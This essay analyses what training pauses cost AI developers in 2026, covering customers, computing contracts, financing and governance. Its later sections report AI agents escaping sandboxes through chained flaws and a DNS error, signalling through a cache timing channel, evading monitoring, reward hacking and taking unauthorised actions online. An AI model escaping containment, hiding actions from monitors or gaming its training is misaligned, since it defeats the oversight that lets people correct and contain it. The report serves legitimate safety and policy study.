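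Data from Vercel, whose gateway does a similar job, show no such fall up to July. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic had received more than 60 percent of the spending through Vercel in every month since December 2025, and 65.1 percent in July. The two samples differ even though they cover similar customers. Timing may explain part of the difference, because OpenAI's largest discounts began at the end of July.

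OpenRouter's figures give a rough estimate of K in a market where customers move quickly. Anthropic's share fell by a third in about eight and a half months, which at a steady rate is a little under 5 percent of the remaining share each month. A pausing developer that lost customers at that rate would lose about 2 percent of its business in two weeks and about 9 percent in two months. If only half of its customers were free to leave, it would lose about 1 percent in two weeks and just under 5 percent in two months.

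The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic kept releasing models throughout those months, so a developer that had stopped might lose customers faster. But OpenRouter's customers switch developers unusually readily, so the estimate may also be too high. A smaller share of a growing market may still mean rising revenue, and Ramp's customers spent 42 percent more on AI in July than in June, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. A two-month loss of 5 to 9 percent would still be far more than Microsoft lost on the desktop, where no loss is visible, and far less than the collapse some people expect if a leading developer stops.

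VentureBeat's respondents described switching as taking weeks of engineering, which also limits how much business a developer can lose in a short pause. A company that needs a month to move a working program to another supplier is unlikely to start because the next model is two weeks late. But it can send new work elsewhere immediately. Microsoft's losses of web servers after 2001 were likewise mostly among new sites. New work matters more in AI because usage is growing so fast that the new work soon exceeds what customers had at the start.

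### Two weeks in a seven-week cycle

Microsoft released Windows 2000 in February 2000 and its successor, Windows Server 2003, 38 months later. The two-month stand-down took up about 5 percent of that time. AI developers release new models far more often. R&D World (2026) put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days for the first part of 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. The two-week training pause that OpenAI announced in August equals 29 percent of that 49-day gap. A pause equal to the same share of the gap as Microsoft's would last about two and a half days.

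The 49-day figure is uncertain because R&D World credits it to "one tracker" without explaining which developers it covers or what counts as a frontier release. The average gap depends heavily on which models are counted. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable and most expensive model, in early June, followed by version 5.1 and then version 5.2 on 9 November. If only the Fable models count, the average gap was about 11 weeks, and a two-week pause would be 18 percent of that. Including Opus models, such as Opus 5.5 in September, would make the gap considerably shorter.

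Customers also care less about a developer's own schedule than about how soon a rival offers something better. The technology investor Tunguz (2026) estimated in the post *The AI Colander* that a model remains the best available for about 41 days.

| Length of pause | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two months (Microsoft, 2002) | 38 months between server versions | 5% |
| Two weeks | 49 days between one developer's releases | 29% |
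| Two weeks | About 11 weeks between Claude Fable versions | 18% |
| Two weeks | 41 days as the best model | 34% |
| Two months | 49 days between one developer's releases | About 120% |

These percentages overstate the difference from Microsoft in one respect. Customers notice a late product more than the halt that caused it, and the stand-down probably delayed Windows Server 2003 by two to nine months, or 5 to 24 percent of its 38-month release cycle. At the upper end, that delay was nearly as long, relative to the cycle, as a two-week delay would be for an AI developer, and Microsoft's share of server sales still rose.

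A two-week training pause may also delay the next model by less than two weeks, because a developer can still sell models it has already trained. If the delay is the full two weeks, the developer spends at most two more weeks behind a rival than it otherwise would. The lead changes hands about every six weeks, so customers are used to their supplier being second for a while. A two-month pause is more serious, because a developer could miss a whole release and its rivals could overtake it twice.

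Customers move to new models quickly. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports Vercel's finding that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of its launch and that models have a half-life of about six weeks. If use fell at that rate, a model without a successor would lose 21 percent of its use in two weeks and 63 percent in two months. Those figures overstate what a pausing developer would lose, since many users leave a model for a newer one from the same company. The four paid models that most teams on Vercel's gateway used were all Anthropic's, and one of them, Haiku 4.5, already had a successor on sale.

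### What makes customers leave or return

Many of the customers who changed supplier in 2026 did so because of price. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenAI heavily discounted two of its cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* found that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at full price. Most of the gain came at the expense of other developers, even though the discounted models were no more capable than before.

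Ramp considered Anthropic's Fable 5 the best model on the market, but it cost about twice as much as Sol. A month after its release, Fable 5 made up only 6 percent of the tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge) that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. By September, businesses were telling Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for their staff, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026).

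A developer that stops training can therefore still compete by cutting the prices of its existing models. It would give up revenue to keep customers, and its rivals could respond. By September, price cuts and the shift to cheaper models had lowered the average price in Ramp's data by 41 percent from its March peak. OpenAI then halved the price of two models, Anthropic also cut prices, and in November Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 20 percent below the previous version. In October, the average price fell by 21 percent while spending rose by 1.65 percent, so customers bought nearly 30 percent more tokens for about the same money.

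Capability still matters to the customers who spend most. Kharazian found that 69.5 percent of spending in October went to the developers' top models, slightly more than the month before. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and they are probably the quickest to want a better model. Customer service's share had grown from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent, and Kharazian expects that work to rely on cheaper, faster models. As more spending comes from work of that kind, a developer should lose less business if its top model is late.

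Customers who leave easily can also return easily, and K depends as much on how long they stay away as on how many leave. Suppose a pause drives away customers who bring in 10 percent of a developer's monthly profit. The developer loses a fifth of one month's profit if they return after two months, and 2.4 months' profit if they stay away for two years.

Some developers' customer losses in 2026 were brief. OpenAI's lead in Ramp's spending data in September lasted less than a week, and only about a third of those who tried its discounted models kept using them. David Zhu, who runs the software company Reevo, told the Wall Street Journal that he was moving work from Anthropic to OpenAI to save money and depend less on one supplier, and that he might change his mind again. Companies that use two suppliers have little reason to drop one completely, but a company that has spent six weeks rebuilding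 a working program around a rival's model will not hurry to undo the work. A long pause is therefore likely to cost a developer more per week than a short one, because more customers have time to finish moving.

Safety measures can attract some customers and put off others. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping users' data for 30 days, citing trust and safety. David Hsu, the head of the software company Retool, told the Journal that his company never used the model because of this policy, since Retool's contracts normally promised that all data would be deleted. But he said the main reason Retool now mostly uses OpenAI is that OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-5.6 models, which include Terra, Luna and Sol. He estimated that he spends about 20 percent less as a result. Other customers disliked the restrictions on what Fable 5 would do.

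Caution also seems to have won Anthropic some customers. The US Department of Defense had labelled the company a supply chain risk because it blocked the use of its models for surveillance and drones. Ramp links Anthropic's rise to the popularity it gained from opposing the Trump administration in this way. The only evidence is that the two happened at about the same time, and Anthropic had also released a very successful coding tool around then. Buyers who admire a company for refusing military work may also feel differently about a delay to a product they use. Retool avoided Fable 5 because a safety measure would have conflicted with its promises to its customers. A pause in training would create no such conflict, and a customer satisfied with the current model might hardly notice the pause for the first few weeks.

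## What investors and computing contracts demand of AI developers

A developer must keep paying for its computers during a pause, even if every customer stays. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, slightly less than the payments due.

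In Microsoft's stand-down, W, the cost of labour and idle equipment, was almost all labour. At a frontier developer it is mostly equipment.

These figures come from Anthropic's registration statement, or Form S-1, which a company files with the US stock market regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published it on 26 October and updated it in November.

### Counting the commitments

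Anthropic left the total blank in the October version, so commentators added up the contracts themselves and reached very different answers.

The Wall Street Journal's figure of about $450 billion covers cloud computing agreements lasting seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic posts USD 80.7B loss despite revenue surge ahead of IPO* (2026). The figure apparently excludes more than $160 billion of leases on chips from Broadcom. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up every contract that Anthropic named and got $782 to $807 billion. That total includes the Broadcom leases, $125 to $150 billion for further Google-designed chips (which Anthropic pays for only as suppliers make them available), and about $20 billion for chips from AMD. Adding these three items to the Journal's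 figure gives $756 to $781 billion. Higher amounts for Google and Microsoft in the public version of the filing explain most of the remaining gap.

Reuters had earlier reported, from a confidential draft, that Anthropic's computing commitments were at least $518 billion, and that it would have to pay about 80 percent of this whether or not it used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). That share is about $414 billion, close to the $417 billion that Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* says Anthropic must pay regardless of how its business is doing.

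| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Rent for chips and servers, agreed since late 2025, that Anthropic owes in any case |
| About $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years |
| At least $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade, from the confidential draft |
| $782–807 billion | Every contract named in October, including some that Anthropic can cancel |
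| $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases on 10 November, some running to 2045 |

The last figure is Anthropic's own. It was $5.5 billion higher than the $895.4 billion the company had disclosed eight days earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Whether Anthropic could afford a pause depends less on the total than on the payments due during the pause and the contracts it could leave in time.

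Anthropic could leave very few of its computing contracts. The main exception is a contract for up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, itself an AI developer, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the equipment is running. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. This right would not help in a two-week pause, which is shorter than the notice period. In a six-month pause, Anthropic could give notice on the first day and save about three months of payments, or $9 billion, but it would then have less capacity when it resumed training.

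### Fixed costs and changeable revenue

Anthropic charges mostly by use, so its revenue can fall at any time. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and that many customers have no long-term contract. Anthropic buys most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs depend on its earlier forecasts of demand.

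This arrangement is very profitable while demand grows faster than expected. According to Tom's Hardware, each dollar Anthropic spent on computing brought in $0.40 of revenue in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue had risen much faster than the capacity the company had already ordered. In that quarter Anthropic made its first operating profit, $1.0 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion, according to National Law Review's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7*.

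The profit disappeared in the next quarter. Revenue rose by another 45 percent, but more of the capacity on order had arrived. Computing costs increased from 48 to 58 percent of revenue, and Anthropic made an operating loss equal to 3 percent of revenue. (Its reported net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is much less worrying than it looks. About $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, which arose because investors' convertible notes became more valuable as the company did.)

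By a rough calculation, Anthropic would need average revenue about 50% higher than in the third quarter of 2026 to break even over the year to September 2027. Its costs other than computing were about $7.6 billion in that quarter, or $30 billion a year. Adding the $70.7 billion due under its computing contracts brings the total to about $101 billion, which is about $33 billion more than its revenue would be if revenue stayed level. This treats every payment as an expense of the same year and keeps the other costs unchanged, although the fees that Anthropic pays to sales partners would grow with its revenue.

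Growing by 50% is a modest target for Anthropic, which grew by almost that much in three months. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for the company's main products is nearing saturation, in which case it could struggle to meet its commitments. A pause would then be much more dangerous than in a year of rapid growth.

### What two weeks and six months would leave unused

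In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this, or 66 percent, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion.

Suppose that the $70.7 billion falls due evenly over the year and that the split stays the same. A pause that stopped all training, research and internal use, with nothing in their place, would leave $1.8 billion of capacity unused over two weeks and $23 billion over six months. These are upper limits, because some researchers would still use computers during a training pause, and safety work needs them too.

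| Unused capacity | Two weeks | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| All training, research and internal use stops | $1.8 billion | $23 billion |
| Half of that work continues | $0.9 billion | $12 billion |
| Half continues, and customers take half of the freed capacity | $0.5 billion | $6 billion |

The upper limit for two weeks equals 2.6 percent of a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Microsoft's stand-down lasted four times as long and cost at most about 1 percent of a year's revenue. Relative to revenue, idling all this equipment would therefore cost Anthropic roughly ten times as much per week as the stand-down cost Microsoft.

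None of this would add to Anthropic's bills, however, because it owes the money anyway. If its customers stayed, it would have about as much cash after a two-week pause as without one. But it would have received less for the money, and its next model would either come out later or need extra computing capacity, which costs more at short notice.

The cash loss comes from forgone revenue. Suppose Anthropic's monthly revenue stays at its third-quarter average for six months instead of growing by 10 percent a month, a slightly slower rate than in that quarter. The company would receive about $14 billion less, while its computing bill would stay the same.

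#### Selling the freed capacity

A developer that pauses could sell at least part of the computing capacity this frees if it has more demand than it can serve. Anthropic runs its computers as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and wrote in its filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded what it can supply. OpenAI was also short of capacity and stopped accepting new sign-ups for ChatGPT Pro in September 2026.

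In the first half of the year, Anthropic took in $6.80 in revenue for each dollar of computing it used to serve customers. At that rate, selling 15 percent of the computing capacity freed by a pause would cover the cost of all of it. Anthropic has since cut prices, but even at half that rate it would need to sell only 30 percent. A two-week pause could therefore raise revenue slightly while it lasted, if enough customers were waiting and the equipment suited their work. Anthropic does not disclose how much demand it leaves unmet.

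Filling additional computing capacity would become harder for Anthropic over a six-month pause. Models less than six months old supplied more than 80 percent of its revenue in its latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak, and by the end of the pause it might have no models that new. It would not lose 80 percent of its revenue, since customers buy the newest model partly because it is available, but it would be selling ageing products while its rivals released new ones.

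### Reserves and the price of new money

Anthropic had plenty of money when it filed. On 30 June it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, having raised $141.1 billion in its history, according to figures Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in his newsletter, thezvi. It had used up less than $10 billion of its investors' money. Understanding AI found only two companies outside banking with larger cash reserves, Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

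The stock market listing added much more. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its announced range of $70 to $78. The company sold 956 million shares and its founders sold another 23 million. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other business partners agreed to buy a further $26 billion of shares privately, which brought the total to more than $107 billion. About $105 billion of that went to Anthropic before fees. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, the first day of trading, and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's market value at the close at about $1.3 trillion.

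Anthropic's June reserves and the new money total roughly $237 billion, which would cover its costs of $101 billion a year for about 2.3 years without any revenue. Microsoft's $38.65 billion in June 2002 would have lasted almost exactly as long at its spending rate then. But Microsoft had no material long-term debt and had earned its reserves by selling software. Anthropic's reserves came almost entirely from investors, and after those 2.3 years it would still owe its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

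#### Whether a pause would make money dearer

The listing gives some evidence about F, the extra cost of financing. On 12 September, while Anthropic was preparing the sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI development. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* describes speculation that the banks would lower the price or postpone the sale. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter had invested in Anthropic, answered that "the market knows how to price risk".

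Prospective buyers lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value that autumn, from as much as $2 trillion in early October to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion in November. According to The Paypers, the reductions followed a briefing on the company's finances and a 6.4 percent fall in the Nasdaq 100 index on 5 November. Amodei's appeal to slow down had come weeks earlier, so slower growth seems to have worried investors more. But he had asked the whole industry to slow, and investors may have reasoned that Anthropic would keep its position. They might have reacted differently if the company had stopped alone.

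A lower share price would not affect the money Anthropic has already raised, but it would matter the next time the company sold shares. If a pause reduced the share price by 20 percent, Anthropic would have to issue a quarter more shares to raise $50 billion. At the old price, the extra shares would have been worth $12.5 billion. A company with enough cash can wait for the price to recover, so F is smallest for a developer that pauses soon after raising money.

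Some contracts can raise a developer's financing costs even if investors' views don't change. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic can pay for part of its chip leases by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that the notes carry 9 percent interest, but if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and the notes may also convert into shares at 85 percent of the market price. On the full amount, the higher rate would add nearly $1.7 billion a year in interest, and conversion would give the holder shares worth $49 billion for $42 billion of debt. A two-week pause seems unlikely to decide whether Anthropic meets the conditions, but a six-month one could.

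Other lenders have less to fear from a pause. In October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion to buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion. This promise should reassure the lenders and keep F lower. It also gives Broadcom a strong financial interest in Anthropic's growth.

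#### OpenAI's dependence on investors

OpenAI still raises money privately. Two people told Reuters that in October 2026 it was hurrying to secure funding commitments before Anthropic's listing. It was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, not counting the new money. One of the two people said OpenAI had told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment, according to The Paypers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that going public then would be ill-advised, given "everything happening with safety".

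At the end of 2025, OpenAI was forecasting an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, about three-quarters of its expected revenue, and had planned to spend $1.4 trillion on computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025). Forecasts that old deserve little weight. Anthropic was then projecting no profit until 2028, but it had its first profitable quarter two years early. Still, if OpenAI's losses come anywhere near the forecast, it will have to raise money from investors repeatedly, and a pause just before a funding round could cost it far more than one just after.

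### Who can overrule the investors

Investors who dislike a pause could try to replace the managers who ordered it, but at Anthropic they would fail as long as the founders agreed with each other. Amodei and his six co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the company sells. National Law Review compared seven versions of the registration statement and found that the founders added this share during drafting. If the founders cannot agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's, so the other shareholders would decide.

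The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its mission, elects a majority of the company's board, so shareholders do not choose most of the directors. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he considers it a good governance body rather than a safety body. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. That gives them a legal defence for pausing but does not oblige them to pause.

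OpenAI's investors have similarly little formal power. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a non-profit foundation has appointed the directors of the business, which is also a public benefit corporation. But employees have power too. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman and took him back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Employees who hold shares have their own reasons to dislike a long pause, and formal control of the company would not stop them from resigning.

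The founders' wealth also depends on the share price. They own about 10 percent of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If a pause cut the price by 20 percent, they would lose about $30 billion on paper. Gates also had most of his fortune in Microsoft when he ordered the stand-down, but nobody expected it to cut the company's value by a fifth.

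#### Whether Anthropic would slow down alone

Anthropic warned investors in its registration statement that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to a passage quoted by Yeni Şafak. It also warned that it might discover dangerous abilities only after releasing a model and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). These warnings alert shareholders to possible delays but don't commit Anthropic to any.

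Mowshowitz concluded from the whole document that Anthropic would not slow its general pace of work unless the rest of the industry did, and that the only step it would take alone was to admit outside evaluators. In his reading, the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* adds that the company presented more powerful models as necessary to make AI safer. An investor who accepts that argument has little reason to expect a long pause.

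Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports his written pledge that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The pledge is compatible with the prospectus if the pledge covers a particular model that Anthropic has reason to think unsafe, and the prospectus covers the general speed of progress. The two conflict if Anthropic comes to believe that the general speed makes its models unsafe.

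Investors might welcome a short pause for a specific danger. If an accident would destroy a tenth of Anthropic's market value, or $130 billion, a two-week pause that costs only $1.8 billion in unused capacity would pay for itself by making the accident 1.4 percentage points less likely. A six-month pause costing $23 billion would have to make it 18 points less likely, even before counting lost customers. However, shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Much of the harm would therefore fall on people with no stake in Anthropic, and B would leave it out.

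The founders' votes give them no power over the company's suppliers. Google and Amazon receive shares without voting rights, but Anthropic owes both a minimum payment for computing, whatever its founders decide about training. Amodei told CNBC that he hopes to borrow more once rating agencies consider the company's debt investment grade. They now rate it one step below. Cheaper debt would help Anthropic pay for its computers, but the company would also owe interest during a pause.

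## What happened when AI developers paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work several times in 2026 because of safety problems. Neither ran out of money or visibly lost customers as a result, so competing developers can evidently afford some kinds of pause. But neither company stopped all its work, most of the pauses were shorter than Microsoft's stand-down, and the two companies paused at almost the same time.

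### OpenAI's halt in July and August

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into computer systems. It kept them in sandboxes, which it describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

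On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for models in training. It soon restored a more limited version, then reviewed its research projects one by one to decide which could resume. As part of this slowdown, it stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to its scores. OpenAI disclosed the halt on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Customers were therefore unlikely to have left because of the halt while it was under way.

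By then OpenAI was also worried about Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for such a model even during development. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also kept its largest planned RL run, for a future version of Astra, on hold until 28 August. That hold lasted at most 39 days, counting from the shutdown on 20 July.

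OpenAI's products stayed on sale throughout. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers also went on, Fortune reports.

OpenAI did not say how much the halt cost. It wrote that the tighter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave a figure only for monitoring. The software that watches its models for dangerous behavior needs roughly 20 percent as much computing as running those models does. With a fixed amount of computing, this leaves a sixth less for the work itself. The figure varies a good deal between projects and applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. Monitoring may well cost more than the halt in the long run, because it continues after the halt ends.

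Much of the equipment stayed in use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, when the company tightened the rules for Astra-class models, the computing that researchers gave these models in RL fell by 59.2 percent. The computing they gave other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. However, RL training had already dropped sharply after the shutdown on 20 July, so the 2 percent covers only the later, narrower restrictions.

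W, the cost of labour and idle equipment, can therefore be very small when a developer pauses one model and has others to work on. But this also makes the pause less useful for slowing AI research in general. In August, the average active experimenter at OpenAI ran more experiments than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI also had much more computing power by then.

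On 1 September, 25 days after slowing Astra's development, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it explained that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release and planned to make the model available soon, though at first only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

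Customers may notice the safeguards more than they noticed the halt. OpenAI warned that the checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and would at first cause more friction than the company wanted. A customer whose task stops halfway has a clearer reason to try another supplier than one whose supplier has paused part of its training for two weeks.

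### Eleven days in September

OpenAI had to stop again 23 days after it restarted its largest run. It had replaced its frontier models' live internet access during training with an "offline world" of stored web pages. On 20 September, an internal research model that was stuck on a search task found a configuration error in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used the error to reach a public chatbot. Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop for two and a half hours. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch had failed.

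OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after a pause that it counted as "11 days", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This pause was shorter than the one in the summer but seems to have covered more of the company's work. Customers could still use the models already on sale.

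During those eleven days, OpenAI had teams of its own models attack its research environment. It told them to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, or contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The agents got out of their virtual machines by combining several software flaws. After July, OpenAI had kept a few connections open to services for recording measurements, keeping logs and checking identities, and the agents found flaws in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some agents passed information to each other by changing the contents of a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load.

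The agents did this kind of work in days, while Microsoft's engineers needed two months to read through Windows. This may be one reason eleven days seemed enough to OpenAI. Infobae reports that the agents found considerably fewer new flaws as the campaign went on, although OpenAI warned that more capable models might find others.

OpenAI did not say what the halt had cost. By the rough method applied earlier to Anthropic, eleven days without any training, research or internal use would leave up to $1.4 billion of capacity unused at a company with Anthropic's computing bill. OpenAI probably lost much less than the equivalent maximum for its own bill, because the attacks on its environment used a vast amount of computing. It also took on new permanent costs. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI said it had reserved substantial computing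 for continuous testing of this kind. It also made such tests part of deciding whether training can go ahead.

Whether the halts were worthwhile for OpenAI depends on B, the losses they prevented, which nobody has estimated. The summer halt did not prevent the escape in September, just as Microsoft's stand-down did not prevent the SQL Slammer worm. But the second halt uncovered weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other companies' systems. Everyone who uses Brotli benefits from that discovery, so most of its value is not part of OpenAI's B.

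Two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses. They reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

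OpenAI also delayed a product. Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions. On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI cited Astra as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. If Astra was still unreleased that day, it was at least 18 days past its planned release.

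This release delay is more likely to have lost OpenAI customers than either halt in training, because it withheld something they might have bought. More delays may follow, because OpenAI now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and must make a detailed case for safety before some work can proceed. OpenAI acknowledged that the requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

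### Anthropic's feature halt and its pauses in August

Anthropic came closest to repeating Microsoft's 2002 stand-down. In early April its security staff decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and by early summer most had done so, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The halt therefore lasted about as long as Microsoft's, and possibly longer.

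Anthropic's halt came before the summer's break-ins. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* notes that Anthropic decided at about the same time not to release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Unlike Zoom and Okta, Anthropic was not responding to a failure its customers already knew about, so its halt is a better test of what a company loses by stopping.

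The halt in feature work doesn't appear to have hurt Anthropic's sales. Between April and June, Anthropic made its first operating profit and, according to Ramp's data, passed OpenAI in the number of paying businesses. It still finished a new model, Claude Fable 5, and released it in early June. Customers could do without new features because they were mainly buying the model, whereas the features of Windows were Microsoft's product.

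The halt was also small. It involved 150 Anthropic engineers, while Microsoft trained more than 50 times as many people. If each engineer cost $1 million a year, three months of their time would cost less than $40 million, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. This estimate excludes the researchers who changed jobs and any revenue the missing features would have earned.

In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments, the simulated tasks in which its models train. Its staff had been creating environments faster than they could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. Over about a month, they rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, fixing them before putting them back. Anthropic had dealt with an earlier case in February with less disruption. When it saw signs that a model in training was gaming its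 scores, it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point.

These efforts didn't prevent later incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, because an outside company's test environment had mistakenly given them internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

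Anthropic responded by pausing outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber evaluations. It also stopped using the riskier RL environments for several weeks. By 31 August most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had set no date for restarting the outside evaluations, but Anthropic says in its post that they have resumed under stricter rules.

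Anthropic gave no figure for the cost of either pause. Stopping evaluations costs a developer little in the short term, since customers don't buy them and training can continue. Stopping them could even be harmful if the developer kept improving a model that fewer people were testing. The pause in RL is better evidence of what a developer will give up for safety, although it didn't cover the less risky environments.

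### A model taken off the market

The other halts left products on sale, but in June Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes the suspension of Anthropic's latest models, which came in the same month that the company had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations. Josh Kamdjou, head of the email security company Sublime Security, thought access to Mythos did not necessarily need restricting yet. In his view, a model that understands a flaw is still far from being able to carry out an attack.

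If Anthropic chose the suspension freely, it would be good evidence that a developer can afford a withdrawal. If a government required it, it would show only that Anthropic survived one. Kamdjou's remarks about the difficulty of regulating such models suggest a government role but don't establish one, so it is safer not to count the suspension as a voluntary pause.

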